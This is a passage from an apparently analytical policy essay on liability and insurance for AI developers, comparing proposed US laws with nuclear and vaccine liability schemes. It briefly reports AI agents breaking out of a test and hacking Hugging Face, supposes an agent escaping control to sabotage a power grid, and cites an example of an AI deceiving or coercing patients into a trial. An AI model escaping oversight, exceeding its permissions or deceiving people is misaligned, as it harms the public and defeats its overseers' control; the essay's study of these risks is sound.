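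SB 315 does not let individuals sue a developer for violating it. The similar laws in California and New York don't either, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence or product liability claims, so this protects developers much less than a liability shield would. Illinois got stronger safety duties than SB 3444 offered without giving developers immunity in return.

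### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) in June 2025. It would protect developers when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The bill sets no minimum level of harm, so it would cover everyday mistakes that SB 3444 did not. It would not cover a rogue AI system that attacks a power grid, because no professional would be using the system to serve a client.

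The developer would have to publish a model specification and a model card describing how it trained and tested the product. It could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444 allowed much broader redactions. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limits and failures.

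The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The act would not protect developers from liability for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The RISE Act rests on the assumption that the professional is best placed to catch the product's mistakes. The 1986 vaccine law rests on a similar assumption, since it lets makers warn doctors instead of parents. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a careless doctor doesn't notice, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice. But if the doctor used the tool sensibly and nobody could have seen the error, the patient may get nothing from either the doctor or the developer. As these tools improve, doctors may have less reason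 to question them, and more patients could go uncompensated. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, but Congress had not enacted it by its proposed start date of December 1, 2025.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, relied on private certification instead. The state would have approved outside organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have protected developers in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. This is stricter than letting a developer publish its own plan, because someone else has to judge whether the plan is good enough. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers may compete by being lenient. Victims would lose every claim over a certified model if certification were a complete defense, but if it only created a presumption that the developer had been careful, they could still win by showing that the certifier had missed something.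 The bill did not pass, and later that year California enacted a law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices.

| Bill | Who would be protected | From which claims | Main conditions | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophes involving certain weapons or autonomous criminal conduct | Published protocol and report; no intent or recklessness | None |
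| RISE Act | Developers of AI products that professionals use | Errors in serving clients | Published documents and updates; no recklessness or willful misconduct | None, but they could sue the professional |
| SB 813 | Developers of certified models | Personal injury and property damage | Certification by an approved organization | None |

### Federal safety bills in 2026

The FRONTIER Act would use outside verification without giving developers a liability shield in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it in July 2026 with other representatives from both parties. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

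The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, defined as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have to report at least every six months.

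Developers that break these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. The government could impose these fines without waiting for an accident, as it can with nuclear contractors.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no liability shield and no new right for victims to sue. The act would override some state AI safety rules but preserve laws that apply generally, which presumably include negligence and product liability. It could still affect lawsuits indirectly, because victims could use a critical audit as evidence that a developer was careless, and developers could use a favorable one to argue that they took reasonable care.

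In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal duty could help victims who sue for negligence, but how much would depend on whether they could enforce it themselves and whether the draft's override of state AI laws also affected ordinary tort claims. An earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, combined a duty of care with liability for developers and the companies that deploy their models (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

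Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose an imminent, catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has similar limits on emergency orders. These limits restrict regulators but not victims' lawsuits, so they are not a liability shield. But if the government can stop a model only in an emergency, lawsuits become more important for deterring less extreme harm.

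### Who had asked for a federal shield

On September 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI labs were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield." He said the administration would not provide one. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for its AI agents breaking out of a test and hacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

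Bessent said the labs had made this request the week before, but he did not name a lab or a proposal in his published remarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently called for labs to slow down and for the government to help make safety standards binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said governments should put guardrails around the technology. In Pringle's account of these appeals, neither man asked for immunity.

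The clearest public request for a shield was OpenAI's support five months earlier for SB 3444, a state bill. Even then, an OpenAI spokesperson told Politico that the company would work with Illinois on a framework with penalties like those in California and New York. Anthropic had opposed the shield outright. Bessent may have known of private requests, but the public record does not support his suggestion that the labs as a group wanted a shield.

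### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

Several proposals would increase developers' liability. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims when a system harms them (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). In the same session as SB 3444, Illinois senator Rachel Ventura proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which set out rules for suing developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

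The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for states in July 2026. The first would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was negligent, that the model was defective or that it had acted without human control. The second would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible.

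The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about a model's design and training is inside the developer's lab. It also says developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The evidence problem is a good reason to prefer strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. Independent audits would reduce the problem but probably not eliminate it. Strict liability would do little to deter a developer that couldn't pay the damages.

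On October 7, 2026, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan had sponsored the FRONTIER Act less than three months earlier, so she evidently saw safety duties and lawsuits as compatible, as Shavell's model suggests.

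A week before Trahan's release, several Republican and Democratic senators had also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused or go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. By then, a developer asking Congress for a liability shield would have faced opposition from the administration and members of both parties.

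### Who would pay for $3 billion of harm

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and, with nobody directing it, illegally sabotages the computers that run a power grid. The blackout seriously injures 2,000 people. Each has $300,000 in medical costs and lost earnings and $200,000 in pain and suffering, so their losses total $1 billion. The blackout also ruins $2 billion of property. The developer did not know about the danger. It had skipped a test that a careful company would have run, but its published protocol did not call for that test.

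Under ordinary negligence law, the victims could recover the full $3 billion if they proved that the developer's carelessness caused the blackout, and if the developer could pay. Under SB 3444 they would get nothing from the developer, because the harm is above the threshold, the agent acted on its own, and the developer was careless but not reckless. They could still sue the grid's operator if its security had been poor.

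A nuclear-style pool would pay victims without making them prove fault. With the same $500 million of insurance and 95 contributors as the US reactor pool, it would pay the full $3 billion, and each contributor would owe $26.3 million, spread over two years. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If the pool consisted of the five companies that *Wired* named, and each owed at most $158 million, as reactor owners do, it would have only $1.29 billion, including the insurance. Victims would receive 43 cents on the dollar unless Congress approved more money. To pay everyone in full, the five companies would have to contribute $500 million each.

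A vaccine-style program would also pay injured people without requiring proof of fault. Their damages for pain and suffering are below the $250,000 limit, so the program could pay all $1 billion of their losses. But the 1986 program covers only injuries and deaths, so the owners of the ruined property would receive nothing. The fund would also need money in advance, and at the $131 million a year the vaccine tax now raises, it would take almost eight years to collect $1 billion.

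| System | Injured people, who lost $1 billion | Property owners, who lost $2 billion | What the careless developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Up to $1 billion | Up to $2 billion | Up to $3 billion, if it has the money |
| SB 3444 | Nothing from the developer | Nothing from the developer | Nothing |
| Nuclear-style pool, 95 contributors | $1 billion | $2 billion | $26 million |
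| Nuclear-style pool, five contributors | $430 million | $860 million | $158 million |
| Vaccine-style program | $1 billion | Nothing from the program | Only the usual tax |

*The table leaves out legal costs, insurance premiums and the nuclear pool's 5% surcharge. It assumes that a pool short of money pays every victim the same share.*

Under a vaccine-style program, the property owners' position would depend on whether they could still sue. If the law shielded the developer only from injury claims, the owners could try to recover their $2 billion in court, and the developer would still have a strong reason to be careful. If the law barred property claims too, the owners would be no better off than under SB 3444. Injured people could reject the program's award and sue, but the vaccine shield blocks claims over a product's design, so an AI version would have to specify whether skipping a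 safety test counts as a design choice.

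## Proposals to insure AI harm on the nuclear model

In 2024 Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, wrote two short papers that applied the nuclear industry's liability rules to AI. One of them, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid.

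After such an event, victims could claim only against the developer, which would owe damages even if it had been careful. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance. As in Shavell's example of the utility that must buy insurance, the premium would make a developer pay for risks larger than its assets. An insurer that could judge precautions would also charge careful developers less. Trout therefore thought a cap well above what developers could pay themselves need not make them careless.

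Trout also expected insurance to restrain the most optimistic developers. Companies that underestimate the danger may move fastest, and a premium due now is harder to ignore than a possible lawsuit years away. Since no single insurer could cover a catastrophe, insurers would have to form a pool, as they did for reactors. They could then fund safety research through the pool without worrying that a competitor would benefit for free.

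Trout cites INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, as evidence that private oversight can work. But at Peach Bottom, INPO's pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant. Trout agrees that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout turned to losses too large for any insurer, including human extinction. Under the proposal, developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and a regular survey of experts would determine its size. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, a fair fee would be $100 million. Experts would be paid more when their answers proved more common than the group had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. The government could ignore a developer's own estimates when setting that developer's fee. It would spend some of the money on safety research.

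A fee based on a survey of experts would improve on the old nuclear indemnity fee, which depended on a reactor's power and gave owners no reward for running it safely. But a survey can't supply knowledge the experts lack. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would remain to compensate, so the fee would simply be a tax on risky training.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Most general business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default, but insurers are starting to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have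 approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to. But in November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers assess AI risk, said much the same in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

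A few specialists sell policies written for AI. Munich Re sells one that pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers up to $50 million. These limits may suit a business that uses a chatbot, but they are far too low for a company that trains frontier models.

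OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, though this is weak evidence about cover for accidents. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive brings in no outside money unless it buys cover from other insurers.

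Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI covers customers against some copyright claims. These terms don't bind an injured bystander, who can still sue OpenAI.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Their argument is more convincing for everyday errors than for catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A policy with no AI exclusion might therefore still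 not cover a blackout caused by an AI agent.

### Making developers insure one another

Trout warns in a 2025 article that a badly designed insurance requirement could achieve little. If many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price and learn from claims as they arrived. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, and would not let them rely on captives that insure nobody else. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each would lose money if another was careless.

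The history of cyber insurance supports the warning. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements and often reimbursed ransom payments. A single mutual would avoid the price competition. But Trout points out that under negligence law it might try to keep safety standards low, because courts tend to compare a firm's care with normal practice in its industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive, since members would owe damages whatever the normal practice was.

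Even a mutual might not have enough money. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, while the first 2024 paper discussed caps as high as $200 billion. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose adding layers of coverage, as in nuclear power. Insurers would pay first, then the developers together, then the government. CSIS describes the proposal as about $500 million of private insurance followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion, about 25 times what a reactor owner can owe per reactor.

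AIUC led that project and would benefit from a larger insurance market, but the 37 authors also include academics and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also suggest selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. Such bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance coverage, so they would probably play a small part.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that a developer that causes a catastrophe should normally pay until it runs out of money, and that the other developers should pay the rest. This would avoid a major weakness of the nuclear pool, in which a careless owner pays no more per reactor than anyone else. Friedman would let the other developers pay sooner if the company's failure would set back safety work, but the company might have to repay them.

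Friedman would divide the bill among developers by riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is. A company that tested its models more thoroughly would not owe less, so the formula has much the same flaw as the old nuclear fee.

Friedman also expects developers to monitor one another, because each might have to pay for the others' mistakes. Monitoring may be harder for them than for the utilities that founded INPO, which mostly did not compete for customers. Friedman replies that big law firms compete and still insure one another through mutuals. Congress could also exempt safety agreements between developers from antitrust law.

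### A government backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but wait for better data on losses before setting its terms. The government would pay only after insurers and the industry had paid their shares. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on the nuclear industry's. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a framework like the Price-Anderson Act.

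For large reactors, Congress has not promised any money beyond the industry pool, so it is no longer quite right to describe the nuclear system as having a government layer at the top, as CSIS and the AIUC-led group both do. An AI law that guaranteed federal payments would be closer to the 1957 version of the act.

The table compares how these arrangements would work after a $30 billion disaster caused by one of five developers. That developer has $10 billion in assets, and the others can pay whatever they owe. The pool consists of $500 million of insurance and $4 billion from each developer.

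| Arrangement | Developer at fault pays | Other developers pay | Insurers pay | Government pays | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Compulsory insurance of 20, with liability capped at 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Nuclear-style pool | 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Nuclear-style pool with federal backstop | 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
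| Friedman's plan | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Amounts are in billions of dollars and leave out premiums and legal costs.*

The nuclear-style pool would pay victims about twice as much as the developer could alone, but would cut the developer's own loss from $10 billion to $4 billion. Under compulsory insurance, the developer would pay nothing after the disaster, so how careful it was would depend on how closely the insurer had checked it beforehand.

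CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out. But a promise to pay can make firms less careful before any disaster happens, and CSIS cites evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program had this effect. Trout and colleagues reply that the government already bears this risk, because it could hardly refuse to help after a catastrophe. Japan's rescue of TEPCO after Fukushima supports their argument. By committing in advance, the government could at least demand premiums, security measures and transparency in return.

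### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who has worked on state AI liability bills, would deter uninsurable disasters through the courts. No court can collect damages after human extinction, so he would make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some fall ill and sue. The system has done limited harm, but its behavior suggests that its developer risked much greater harm by deploying it.

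Besides ordinary compensation, each patient would receive punitive damages of

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>)*.

*N* is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or deployed the system. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the patient's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total harm the developer could expect to compensate. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how closely the patient's type of injury is linked to the larger danger. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they cut the danger by only 10%. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of *E<sub>P</sub>* across all the injuries.

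Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, *N* is $80 billion. A patient who suffered $1 million of a total $10 million in harm would receive a tenth of *N*, or $8 billion, if their injury was as closely linked to the extinction risk as the average injury. The full $80 billion is four times what Trout thinks insurers could cover for one company, and would bankrupt many developers. Weil's remedy could therefore lead to damages that developers can't pay, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

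Trout also objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. Trout adds that juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. On the probabilities, Weil replies that experts could test whether a model could cause a particular disaster and how likely it would be to do so.

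Weil designed the formula so that developers would gain little by preventing only the small, visible failures. If they halved the minor injuries but left the larger danger unchanged, they would still owe the same punitive damages. But if they prevented every minor injury, they would owe none, however dangerous the system remained. The approach also can't deter disasters that come without smaller accidents first.

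### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A reactor accident happens at a known site with one operator, and inspectors can measure the radiation. By contrast, CSIS points out that AI models are part of millions of business systems, run by tens of thousands of organizations with no single regulator. One defect could harm people in many places at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident." Vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

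Proving the cause may be harder still. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that a startup built on a large developer's model, and the agent orders the wrong doses. The model may have made the mistake, the startup may have set it up badly, or the hospital may have switched off a warning. Trout and colleagues say that without good technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's. Even so, they advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because three companies supply over 80% of the business market and one defect could produce thousands of claims. The startup's insurer might then refuse to pay because the model had failed, and the developer might owe the startup no more than a year's fees.

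Channeling would spare patients from having to work out which company was at fault. Nuclear law sends claims to the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Trout would do the reverse, sending claims to the model's developer and protecting the hospital and the startup, which might then be less careful. Trout replies that as models become more autonomous, developers can prevent accidents more cheaply than users can. A developer could also sue a careless user to recover what it had paid, if the law allowed this.

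Deciding who must contribute to the pool is also difficult. Every reactor needs a license, so the government knows who must contribute. An AI pool would need a threshold, such as the computing power used in training, and a developer just below it could cause a disaster without having contributed. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Making the developer pay for any harm those people cause might stop it from publishing models at all, but exempting it could leave victims with nobody able to compensate them.

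Limiting the scheme to a few defined catastrophes, as Trout proposes, would avoid many of these disputes. The scheme would work best for an event such as a blackout that investigators could trace to one agent. Trout accepts that developers probably wouldn't be liable under current law for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because showing who caused them would be too hard.

These problems affect safety as well as compensation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims can't prove which model harmed them, insurers will pay few claims and have little reason to inspect developers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, write that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to establish who is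 liable. CSIS would therefore start with a national database of AI incidents and licensed organizations to check how companies use AI. Trout and colleagues would have insurers demand a technical investigation before settling any major claim.

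## Whether AI developers are where nuclear and vaccine firms were

Nuclear firms and vaccine makers got their shields under broadly similar conditions:

- Private insurers would not sell enough cover.
- Firms had left the market, or said they would leave or stay out.
- The government wanted the product and had no other ready supplier.
- A regulator could judge the product's safety before people were exposed to it.
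- Investigators could trace injuries to the product and count them.
- Someone could pay the victims.

None of the earlier cases fully met all six conditions. In 1957, for instance, the government could have built reactors itself. Insurance, exit and supply determine whether a government has to offer a shield, while regulation, tracing and compensation determine how well the public fares under one. Frontier developers clearly face an insurance gap and could afford to pay many victims, but otherwise they fit the pattern poorly.

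### The insurance gap and what Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 stock market filing that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Insurers had told Congress much the same about reactors. But nuclear executives cited the lack of coverage as a reason they would not build, whereas Anthropic disclosed it while offering shares to the public.

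About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Companies tend to list everything that could go wrong because they can be sued for hiding serious risks from investors. We therefore can't tell from the warnings how likely Anthropic thinks a ruinous claim is, only that it knows about the exposure and is carrying on without a liability shield.

Sellers notes that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which usually cover customers' or partners' legal losses. General Electric's contracts in 1957 let it stop work if it could not get protection from liability. Anthropic seems instead to have accepted other companies' liability, presumably to win their business.

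### Investment and releases without a shield

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1 filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Investors provided the $141 billion while Anthropic had no protection from injury claims.

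The computing commitments make a threat to leave hard to believe. Anthropic has to keep selling AI to pay for them, so it is closer to a utility with a half-built reactor than to a valve maker with other customers. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. Google and Microsoft could leave more easily because they have other businesses, as General Electric did. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that both agreed in 2026 to let the government test their models before release. The agreements suggest that they intend to keep releasing models.

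Developers sometimes hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The danger of hacking was reason enough, but if fear of lawsuits also played a part, liability worked as intended by helping to delay a dangerous product. The company stayed in business and released other models.

Lawsuits have not driven developers out of the market either. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that the chatbot's design was defective. A year later OpenAI was still selling ChatGPT and was negotiating over a California chatbot law named after Adam (Forlini (2026), *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Florida has sued OpenAI too. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's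 reckoning with scale* (2026), a blog post, treats that case as a preview of what any AI company that goes public will face. The post may be right to object that product liability is slow and unpredictable and pushes companies to restrict their products too much, but a company that restricts its chatbot is still in the market.

The amounts at stake are also small relative to developers' revenue. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest bill it has disclosed, equals about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In the DTP suits of 1984, plaintiffs sought more than 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine. A catastrophe could cost an AI developer far more than any of the current suits, but no developer has had to decide whether to stay in business after a catastrophe.

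### Threats to leave a state or the European Union

Developers have occasionally threatened to leave a jurisdiction, though over regulation more than liability. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU passed the act in 2024, and OpenAI stayed. In a June 2026 proposal, OpenAI cited the act's code of practice, which US companies had signed, as something for Congress to build on. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) reprints and annotates the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

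Meta went further, saying in July 2024 that it would withhold its new models that handle images from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. In September, its license excluded European users from those models. The withdrawal was only partial, since Europeans could still use Meta's text models. The dispute was mainly about privacy rules for training data, which a liability shield would not have changed.

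In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a strict California safety bill, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. He signed a milder law, SB 53, the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)), although President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). No major developer appears to have publicly threatened to leave any of the three states over liability since then.

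Leaving California would do little to reduce a developer's liability. A developer that moves its offices to Texas can still be sued in California for harm it does to Californians. To avoid those suits, it would have to turn away customers in the country's most populous state.

The lack of threats is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can often get what they want by lobbying and then have little reason to threaten anyone. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost its liability provisions after industry pressure. CSIS found that legislators in both California and New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluations, in New York after fierce opposition. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that tech companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that exempted some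 of their main products.

OpenAI's position on a shield has also changed. It backed the Illinois immunity bill in the spring of 2026, but the federal framework it proposed that June included liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor. Khan points out that OpenAI stated this as a single principle and never defined "severe risk," so it could still argue for a narrow version. Even so, OpenAI went further than General Electric, which never told Congress in 1957 that it could accept liability for the worst accidents.

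### China and the government's other suppliers

One of the better arguments that AI fits the pattern is that American politicians and developers want to stay ahead of China. In 1956 some members of Congress feared that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in nuclear power. On September 29, 2026, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote on a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to new models at least 45 days before release. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei is far more worried about AI risk than Cruz, but he too insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

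This supports a shield only if liability would slow American developers much, and so far they have raised and committed enormous sums without a shield. The government has also been willing to reduce their business for the sake of security. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The directive probably reduced the company's sales more than any injury lawsuit had.

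Another argument for the comparison is that the government, and the military in particular, depends on a handful of AI suppliers. But in February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

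Whoever wins, the administration evidently thought it could manage without one of the leading developers, whereas in 1976 the government thought it needed all four vaccine makers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, has agreements with five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

All five might still refuse a particularly dangerous job, such as running AI on networks that control weapons. The government could already indemnify them for such work, one contract at a time, under the 1958 law it used for nuclear weapons contractors. It would not have to protect the same companies from lawsuits by the parents of teenagers who used their chatbots.

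### Small firms and open models

Small companies, and developers that publish their models for anyone to download, have the most credible reason to withdraw. They earn little from each user and can't raise the price of something they give away, so they are in much the same position as the makers of a ten-cent vaccine.

The main reason to leave, though, is the cost of ordinary lawsuits rather than exposure to a catastrophe. Suppose a company with assets of $50 million earns a profit of $5 million a year from support contracts for an open model. The model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $5,000, which gives it no reason to leave. Ten ordinary lawsuits a year that cost $500,000 each to defend would wipe out its profit.

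The Illinois bill, SB 3444, would not have helped such a company. It covered only catastrophes and only the largest developers, which are the least likely to leave.

Compulsory insurance could drive small developers out of the market. A fair premium for the company in this example would be at least $10 million a year, twice its profit. Society is better off with the company in the market only if the researchers and businesses that use its model for free gain more than $5 million a year from it. In that case, there is an argument for subsidizing its insurance. Open models may well meet this condition, since most of their benefits go to people who pay nothing, but nobody has good estimates of the benefits or the risks.

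### Whether regulators can test a model

A shield relies on the regulator to do what lawsuits did, and AI regulators are not ready to do it. Khan writes that the methods for testing severe risks mostly don't exist yet. There is no accepted way to measure how likely people are to lose control of a model, or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. Even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons lack agreed methods. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop these methods together with the companies it tests.

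CAISI also lacks the power to stop a release. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. OpenAI's proposal would make an evaluation mandatory, but CAISI still could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic published a stronger proposal eight days later, modeled on aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan thinks government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

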